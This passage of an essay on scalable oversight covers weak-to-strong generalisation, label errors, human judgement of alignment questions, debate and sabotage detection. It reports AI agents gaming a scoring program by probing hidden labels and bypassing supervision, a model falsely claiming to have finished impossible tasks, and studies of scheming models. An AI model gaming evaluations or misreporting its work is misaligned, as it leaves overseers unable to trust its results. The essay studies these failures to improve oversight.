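1. Train a small, weak model on correct labels, then have it label new questions.
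2. Train a much stronger model on the weak model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to show what it could have achieved.

The researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the strong student scores higher than its weak supervisor. They measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR), a scale on which the weak supervisor's accuracy counts as 0% and that of the strong model trained on correct labels counts as 100%. If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 50%.

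When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a term to the training objective that encouraged the student to trust its own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless it is improved.

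A high PGR can also overstate how much the weak labels helped. Suppose, in the example above, that the strong model is right 75% of the time with no training, and that the student reaches 76%. The PGR is 16/20, or 80%, although the labels added only one point. The SGR is 1/5, or 20%. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained model as their baseline for this reason.

Burns and colleagues also found that students learned their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, before the student had trained on all of the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 15 points, but finding that peak requires correct labels, which a developer would not have. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis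 that the weak model's quality limits the student, and so does training for too long on its labels.

Student models may learn human errors more easily than a weak model's. Larger students copied fewer of their weak supervisors' mistakes, perhaps because their earlier training had not prepared them to predict a smaller model's errors. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including human misconceptions. A student trained on human labels could become very good at predicting what people will say, and give that answer even when it has the information to give a better one.

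Burns and colleagues also made sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. When all the errors fell on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, the student learned them much faster than it learned a weak model's errors. Real labellers may well have equally simple habits, such as preferring confident answers.

Burns and colleagues also note that much of the knowledge in their tests had probably appeared in human-written training text. A future model's superhuman knowledge might not appear in such text, and could be harder to draw out. They suggest using real people to check the comparison, for instance by having third-grade children supervise a strong model.

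### When correct labels fit the wrong rule

Training a model on easy questions can leave some doubt about what it has learned, even if every label is correct. Most people would correctly answer whether 7 is larger than 4, so training on such questions rewards "say what is true" and "say what people believe" equally. The two rules give different answers only on questions that people get wrong, and a developer who uses only easy questions leaves those out.

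In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that train on easy questions and methods that are given no labels. One method of the second kind searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. Earlier work had found that this method can match training on correct labels when the training set is small.

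The team built datasets in which a feature other than truth stood out. One used statements from a political fact-checking website, which had a political leaning as well as a truth value. The researchers wanted the statements sorted by truth, but most methods sorted them by political leaning. In another dataset, a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, which made the methods less accurate at finding the correct one.

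The methods also did worse when some of the questions had no objective answer, and when nearly all the training examples had the same label, as would happen if a developer were looking for rare malicious code. No method consistently did well, and combining easy labels with label-free methods only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier tests may have been too optimistic because their datasets lacked these difficulties.

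Some preferences cannot be learned without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Without labels to reveal this rule, the paper's label-free method did no better than guessing.

### Automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a large improvement, achieved mostly by AI agents, on the problem Burns and colleagues had posed. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. In 2023, student models had recovered only about 10% of the gap on this kind of task.

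Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which ran experiments in parallel and shared their findings, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searches without labels for a direction in the strong model's internal activity that seems to separate true from false. It then gives more weight to training examples where this signal and the weak label agree, so training no longer relies on the weak labels alone.

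It is less clear how widely the agents' methods apply. The team tried two of them on mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, while the other failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained answers, which were poor there. The team also adapted a method with a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, but the gain was half a point, within the margin of error. The researchers suspect they did not draw out the model's preferences well enough. They had tried only one simple way of doing so.

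The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked, though the correct labels stayed hidden. Some of them changed their prediction on a single question and worked out its label from whether the score rose. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see whether they worked, which bypassed both the weak supervisor and the strong student. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. The team also tested the methods on new datasets, which is a better safeguard. The mixed results from those tests are probably a fairer guide than the figure of 0.97.

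In a follow-up in August, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. Their best method for reducing deception beat the ideas of experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The follow-up used benchmarks instead of the answer key, so this result depends on how well the benchmarks measure deception.

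### Scoring without a reliable answer key

All of these studies rely on correct labels for the hard questions, if only to calculate the score. Wen and colleagues could tell that approval had risen without a matching rise in correctness because their tasks had answer keys. A developer who saw only the evaluators' verdicts would have recorded an improvement of 6 to 14 points. Calculating SGR and PGR requires correct labels both to mark the test and to train the model that sets the upper limit.

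An imperfect key is not always a problem. Suppose each test question has two options and the key is wrong on a random share e of them. A model with true accuracy a will then have a measured accuracy of

e + (1 − 2e) × a

Random errors in the answer key shrink every difference in measured accuracy between two models by the same factor, 1 − 2e, where e is the key's error rate. The SGR divides one difference by another, so the factor cancels. In the example with accuracies of 50%, 58% and 60%, a key with 10% random errors would give 50%, 56.4% and 58%, and the SGR would still be 80%.

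Systematic errors can reverse the result. In an invented example with 100 two-option questions, the answer key is wrong on 20 because most experts share a misconception. The same experts label the hard training questions, so a model trained on those labels reproduces all 20 errors and answers 70 of the other 80 questions correctly. The untrained model and the model trained on easy questions are each as accurate on the mislabelled questions as on the rest.

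| | True accuracy | Score against the flawed key |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 60% | 56% |
| Trained on easy questions | 90% | 74% |
| Trained on hard questions | 70% | 90% |
| SGR | 300% | 53% |

On these scores, the best model appears to be well behind the one trained on the experts' mistakes. A developer who relied on the scores would pay for more hard labels and end up with a worse model.

Today's tests are probably not this bad. Reviewers disputed only 3.5% of the labels on GPQA Diamond, and Hase and colleagues chose questions that people had labelled reliably. A developer also needs far fewer correct labels to test a model than to train one, since 400 questions are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about five percentage points. When several specialists can settle the questions given enough time and money, a small, carefully checked test set can show whether training on cheap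 labels has worked.

For questions that no specialist can settle, such as unsolved scientific problems, a developer can only test a method on questions with known answers and hope it works as well on the rest. Hase and colleagues say their results may not extend to such problems. Canavan and colleagues' experiments suggest that a method that finds the truth on ordinary test questions may instead follow political leaning or somebody's opinion on other data. Without correct labels, the developer might not notice.

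## From exam questions to judgements about alignment

Many of the judgements that matter for alignment have no answer key, unlike exam questions. One labeller may have to decide whether a model's explanation of its own advice is honest. Another may have to predict from a model's reasoning whether its answer will be harmful. A third may have to decide whether an experiment supports the conclusion that a new model is safe to release.

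The best way to test whether exam accuracy predicts how well people judge alignment would be to give the same people both tasks. Without such a study, it helps to look at how the tasks differ and whether each difference makes exam scores overstate or understate that ability.

### How the tasks differ

GPQA questions have known answers, but perhaps nobody knows why a model recommended a particular drug. A pharmacist could confirm every step of the model's explanation without learning whether the model used those steps. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) cites several experiments in which researchers intervened on models and found that the written reasoning often did not reflect how the models reached their answers. Exam scores probably overstate how well people judge such cases, because test designers, including QuALITY's, discard questions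 without a clear answer.

Experts may also disagree about alignment. GPQA's experts far outscored its non-experts, so a developer who hires experts for such questions gets much better labels. But if specialists are divided over whether we can learn much about one model from an experiment on another, a developer who hires more of them will find out how divided they are but still won't know who is right. In such cases, exam results overstate how much expertise helps.

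A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, but someone reading a safety experiment has to think of the relevant flaw without a list. Test writers include tempting wrong options, but finding an unlisted flaw is still likely to be harder than recognising a listed one, so exam scores again overstate how well people can judge such experiments.

A GPQA question fits on a page, but a safety experiment may involve thousands of lines of code and many transcripts, so GPQA scores would overstate the accuracy of a labeller in a hurry. Scores from timed reading tests could understate a labeller's accuracy, because a developer can give the labeller a whole day.

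Finally, a model trained on labellers' approval can learn what they miss, as the study by Wen and colleagues suggested. Exam questions don't adapt in this way, so exam scores would overstate how well the same people do against such a model. Models already misreport their work in some tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. The testers could tell that these claims were false because they knew the tasks were impossible.

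Some alignment judgements are much easier than graduate science. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of spotting a bus in a photograph, which people do reliably even though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. Telling whether a reply explains how to smuggle drugs is probably similar. Someone who got every GPQA question wrong could still label such replies accurately, and their exam score would badly understate this ability.

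### Predicting unsafe answers from a model's reasoning

Chan and colleagues tested people on the second of the three judgements. They used open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Extra training on mathematics and science had made these models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Participants read a harmful request and the model's complete reasoning, then predicted whether the answer would be safe (a refusal) or unsafe. An automated evaluator provided the gold label by judging the model's actual answer.

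The participants were seven computer science graduate students at Brown University who all worked with language models. Each group judged 60 cases, but only one group received 100 labelled examples to learn from.

| | Accuracy | F1 for safe answers | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labelled examples | 76% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Without labelled examples | 78% | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Up to 75% of the answers in the data were unsafe, so someone who predicted "unsafe" every time could come close to an accuracy of 78%. That strategy would get an F1 score of 0, because F1 combines the share of "safe" predictions that were right with the share of safe answers that people identified. Kappa measures how often people agreed, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

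If 15 of the 60 answers were safe, the scores in the second row would mean that a typical participant correctly called about nine of them safe, but also called about seven of the 45 unsafe answers safe. Nearly half of the 16 or so answers this person cleared would have been unsafe.

The usual correction for chance would hide how little 78% accuracy improves on always answering "unsafe", which is right 75% of the time. With two options, the correction gives a score of 0.56 because it uses a guesser's 50% accuracy as the baseline. With 75% as the baseline, the score is only 0.12.

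Participants said the reasoning seldom clearly signalled what would follow. In one example, the model recognised that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the instructions anyway. Some participants relied on the length of the reasoning or on words like "illegal", but found that neither consistently matched the outcome. One spent more than an hour on the labelled examples without finding a workable strategy, and another estimated that studying them all properly would take at least 12 hours. The group that had the examples scored lower, but with only seven people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

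These students had enough general education and reading ability, and none reported trouble following the text, but the text was often a poor guide to the answer. A simple classifier trained on the same 100 examples, using the model's internal activity instead of the text, had the highest F1 score on the 60 cases. In a larger test on one of the models, this kind of classifier scored 0.69, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning. There is little reason to think that people with better exam results would have done much better from the text alone.

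A labeller in ordinary training would have an easier job because they could read the finished answer. Predicting the answer from the reasoning matters mainly if a developer wants to stop a harmful answer early or hopes to learn a model's intentions from its reasoning. The study also covers only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests, in models given no further safety training.

### Experts labelling interpretability failures

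For judgements about a model's internals, even the reference answers may be one person's opinion. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each of which should ideally respond to a single concept. People can't inspect them all, so researchers have language models explain each feature and score the explanations with automated tests, some run by language models.

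Three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, checked this process on 16,384 features of Google's Gemma 2 model. They assigned each feature to one of five categories. The explanation could be good, miss a pattern in spelling, or miss a pattern in context. The problem could also be in the feature itself, which might respond to nothing coherent or arbitrarily share a concept with another feature.

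Each expert made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand in about two hours, and a classifier trained on those judgements labelled the remaining features. For comparison, one of the paper's authors spent about eight hours labelling 233 features, after reading suggestions from Claude Opus 4.8 but without seeing the experts' labels. The scores below measure agreement with this author's labels, using F1 averaged across the five categories so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

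| Source of the labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the classifier's labels with experts' labels, rather than from experts correcting one another. The individual experts scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on features they had inspected themselves, while the classifier's labels scored between 0.23 and 0.29. Together, the three experts had inspected all 233 features, so none of the classifier's labels remained. Replacing them added a net 158 correct labels across the three sessions, while majority voting added nine. Only 33 features had labels from more than one expert, so the study provides little evidence about whether groups judge better than individuals.

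With the classifier's help, each of the three experts still identified between 67% and 87% of the features that responded to nothing coherent, whereas the automated scores flagged 10% and marked 58% as well explained. All three experts also concluded that such features were the most common kind of failure.

One case shows how hard it is to score such work. An expert saw the explanation "missing" for a feature, found few matches for that idea in the example texts, and marked the explanation as inadequate. The expert then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict. Kim and colleagues count this as anchoring, because the expert had read the explanations before the examples and may have been looking for support. It could also have been a sensible correction, and there is no answer key to settle which it was.

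Another failure could be seen only by comparing features. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. The explanation of each feature was accurate, but an expert who compared the two saw that the division between them was arbitrary. An exam question about either feature alone would not have tested for this.

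When two experts labelled the same feature, their agreement was moderate to substantial, with kappas between 0.48 and 0.66. They differed mostly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained. Kim and colleagues recommend a shared set of examples for each category. This would probably make labels more consistent, but they could still be wrong if the shared standard is wrong.

### Dividing a hard judgement into smaller ones

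Several methods of scalable oversight rely on dividing a judgement that is too hard for one person into parts that people can judge reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that some of these parts will still require judgements on which experts disagree.

Evidence about whether a new model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own, might include an experiment in which researchers trained a smaller model to deceive and then showed that a test could detect the deception. Checking whether the test's code ran correctly is manageable, but it is much harder to judge how far the result applies to a larger model that nobody trained to deceive. A mistake in that judgement could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

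Division would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole. The paper leaves open how far this is true in alignment research.

Combining the answers is a further difficulty, even when each one is correct. Suppose the chance that a model is scheming is 50% before any research, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, the odds are 2 to 1, and there is still a one in three chance that the model is scheming. A person who checked all ten papers and found no mistakes could therefore still be far too confident that the model is not scheming.

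Other sciences often recover from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. The paper raises the concern that alignment researchers will not have the same opportunity, because a company that wrongly concludes its model is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error.

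Some evidence bears on the third judgement, whether to believe a safety experiment. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in earlier work struggled to tell the code of a real research project from a subtly sabotaged copy. In the paper's own tests, which used AI judges, debate gave little or no benefit. Sending many AI agents to look for specific kinds of sabotage scored about 0.09 higher than using a single judge, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this difference was within the margin of error.

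Sabotage is convenient to study because the person who inserted it knows the answer. An honest experiment with working code can also fail to support its conclusion, but then there is no known answer to check judgements against.

### Adding up partial answers

Dividing a task may work better when each part belongs to a field whose specialists can answer it. In Yin and colleagues' method, for example, each specialist only confirms or rejects the option from their own field.

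An invented example shows how these partial answers can be combined. Suppose a safety test can miss a model's deception for five reasons, such as a bug in the scoring code or too small a sample, and exactly one applies each time. An AI system names a reason for each of 500 tests that missed deception. For each test, the developer picks one of five specialists at random and asks whether the fault was in their area.

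The specialist will say yes about 100 times, and each yes reveals the true reason. Suppose the AI named that reason in 60 of these cases, for an accuracy of 60%. The other 400 answers each rule out one reason, and suppose the AI had named the ruled-out reason in 40 of them, or 10%. Each of these answers rules out only one of the four wrong reasons, so the AI's error rate is about four times 10%, or 40%, which also gives an accuracy of about 60%.

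With K options and an AI accuracy of A, the number of rejections needed to match the precision of one full answer is

1 + (K − 2) / A

which is six in this example. The 400 rejections are worth about 67 full answers, so the developer has the equivalent of 167 instead of 100. The standard error of the estimate, which measures how much it is likely to vary by chance, falls from 4.9 percentage points to 3.8. To identify the true reason in a single case by elimination, the developer would need four of the five specialists to reject their own option.

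The estimate is sensitive to wrong rejections, though. Suppose each specialist overlooks one in five faults in their own area. Then 20 of the 100 yes answers become rejections, including 12 where the AI had named the true reason. The AI now appears to have chosen a ruled-out reason in 52 of 420 cases, and the accuracy estimated from rejections drops from 60% to about 50%. Fewer than 5% of the rejections are wrong, but the estimate drops this much because the formula multiplies their effect by four.

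Yin and colleagues tested their method on medical and financial questions, where the options can be matched to specialties. They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI systems, and the resulting systems performed better. Some alignment problems may also divide by specialty, since a programmer can say whether the scoring code had a bug without any view on scheming. But an experiment may have two flaws at once, or one that was not on the list, and no specialist is responsible for noticing either case. The method also would not have helped Kim and colleagues' experts much, because they mainly disagreed over how strictly to apply a category.

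### How good human judges need to be

Geoffrey Irving, who helped to propose debate in 2018, co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* but also contributed to a more hopeful plan. Hilton and colleagues (2025) argue in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate could solve the problem of giving a model the right training objective. The plan also requires guarantees that training explores enough possibilities, a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem, and "good human input". People would have to give good answers to the questions that debate leaves for them, though they would not have to judge the whole of a difficult argument.

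Sandwiching experiments can test part of this requirement, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recommends experiments much like them. It also suggests testing whether non-experts with AI help can reproduce the correct results of completed research that is too recent for the model to have learned. GPQA-style experiments are useful here even if their scores don't carry over to alignment data, because a method that cannot help people with chemistry is unlikely to help them judge whether a model is scheming. Success with chemistry would be weaker evidence about how well the method works for alignment, since experts mostly agree on the answers to the chemistry questions.

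Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is much more pessimistic. He debated scalable oversight with Irving at a conference in August 2026 (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, is probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving signalled strong disagreement, using a hand signal they had agreed on.

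Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so it is broader than a claim about individual judges. An institution could have access to excellent judges and still hire too few of them, rush them or ignore their findings. Some of these failures would be cheap to avoid. Kim and colleagues' experts took about 80 seconds of work for each feature they placed in a final category by hand. At that rate, one expert could categorise all 16,384 features in about nine working weeks, for around $25,000 at the study's rate of pay. Doing so would replace the classifier's labels, which were the least accurate, but experts would still disagree about what counts as a good explanation.
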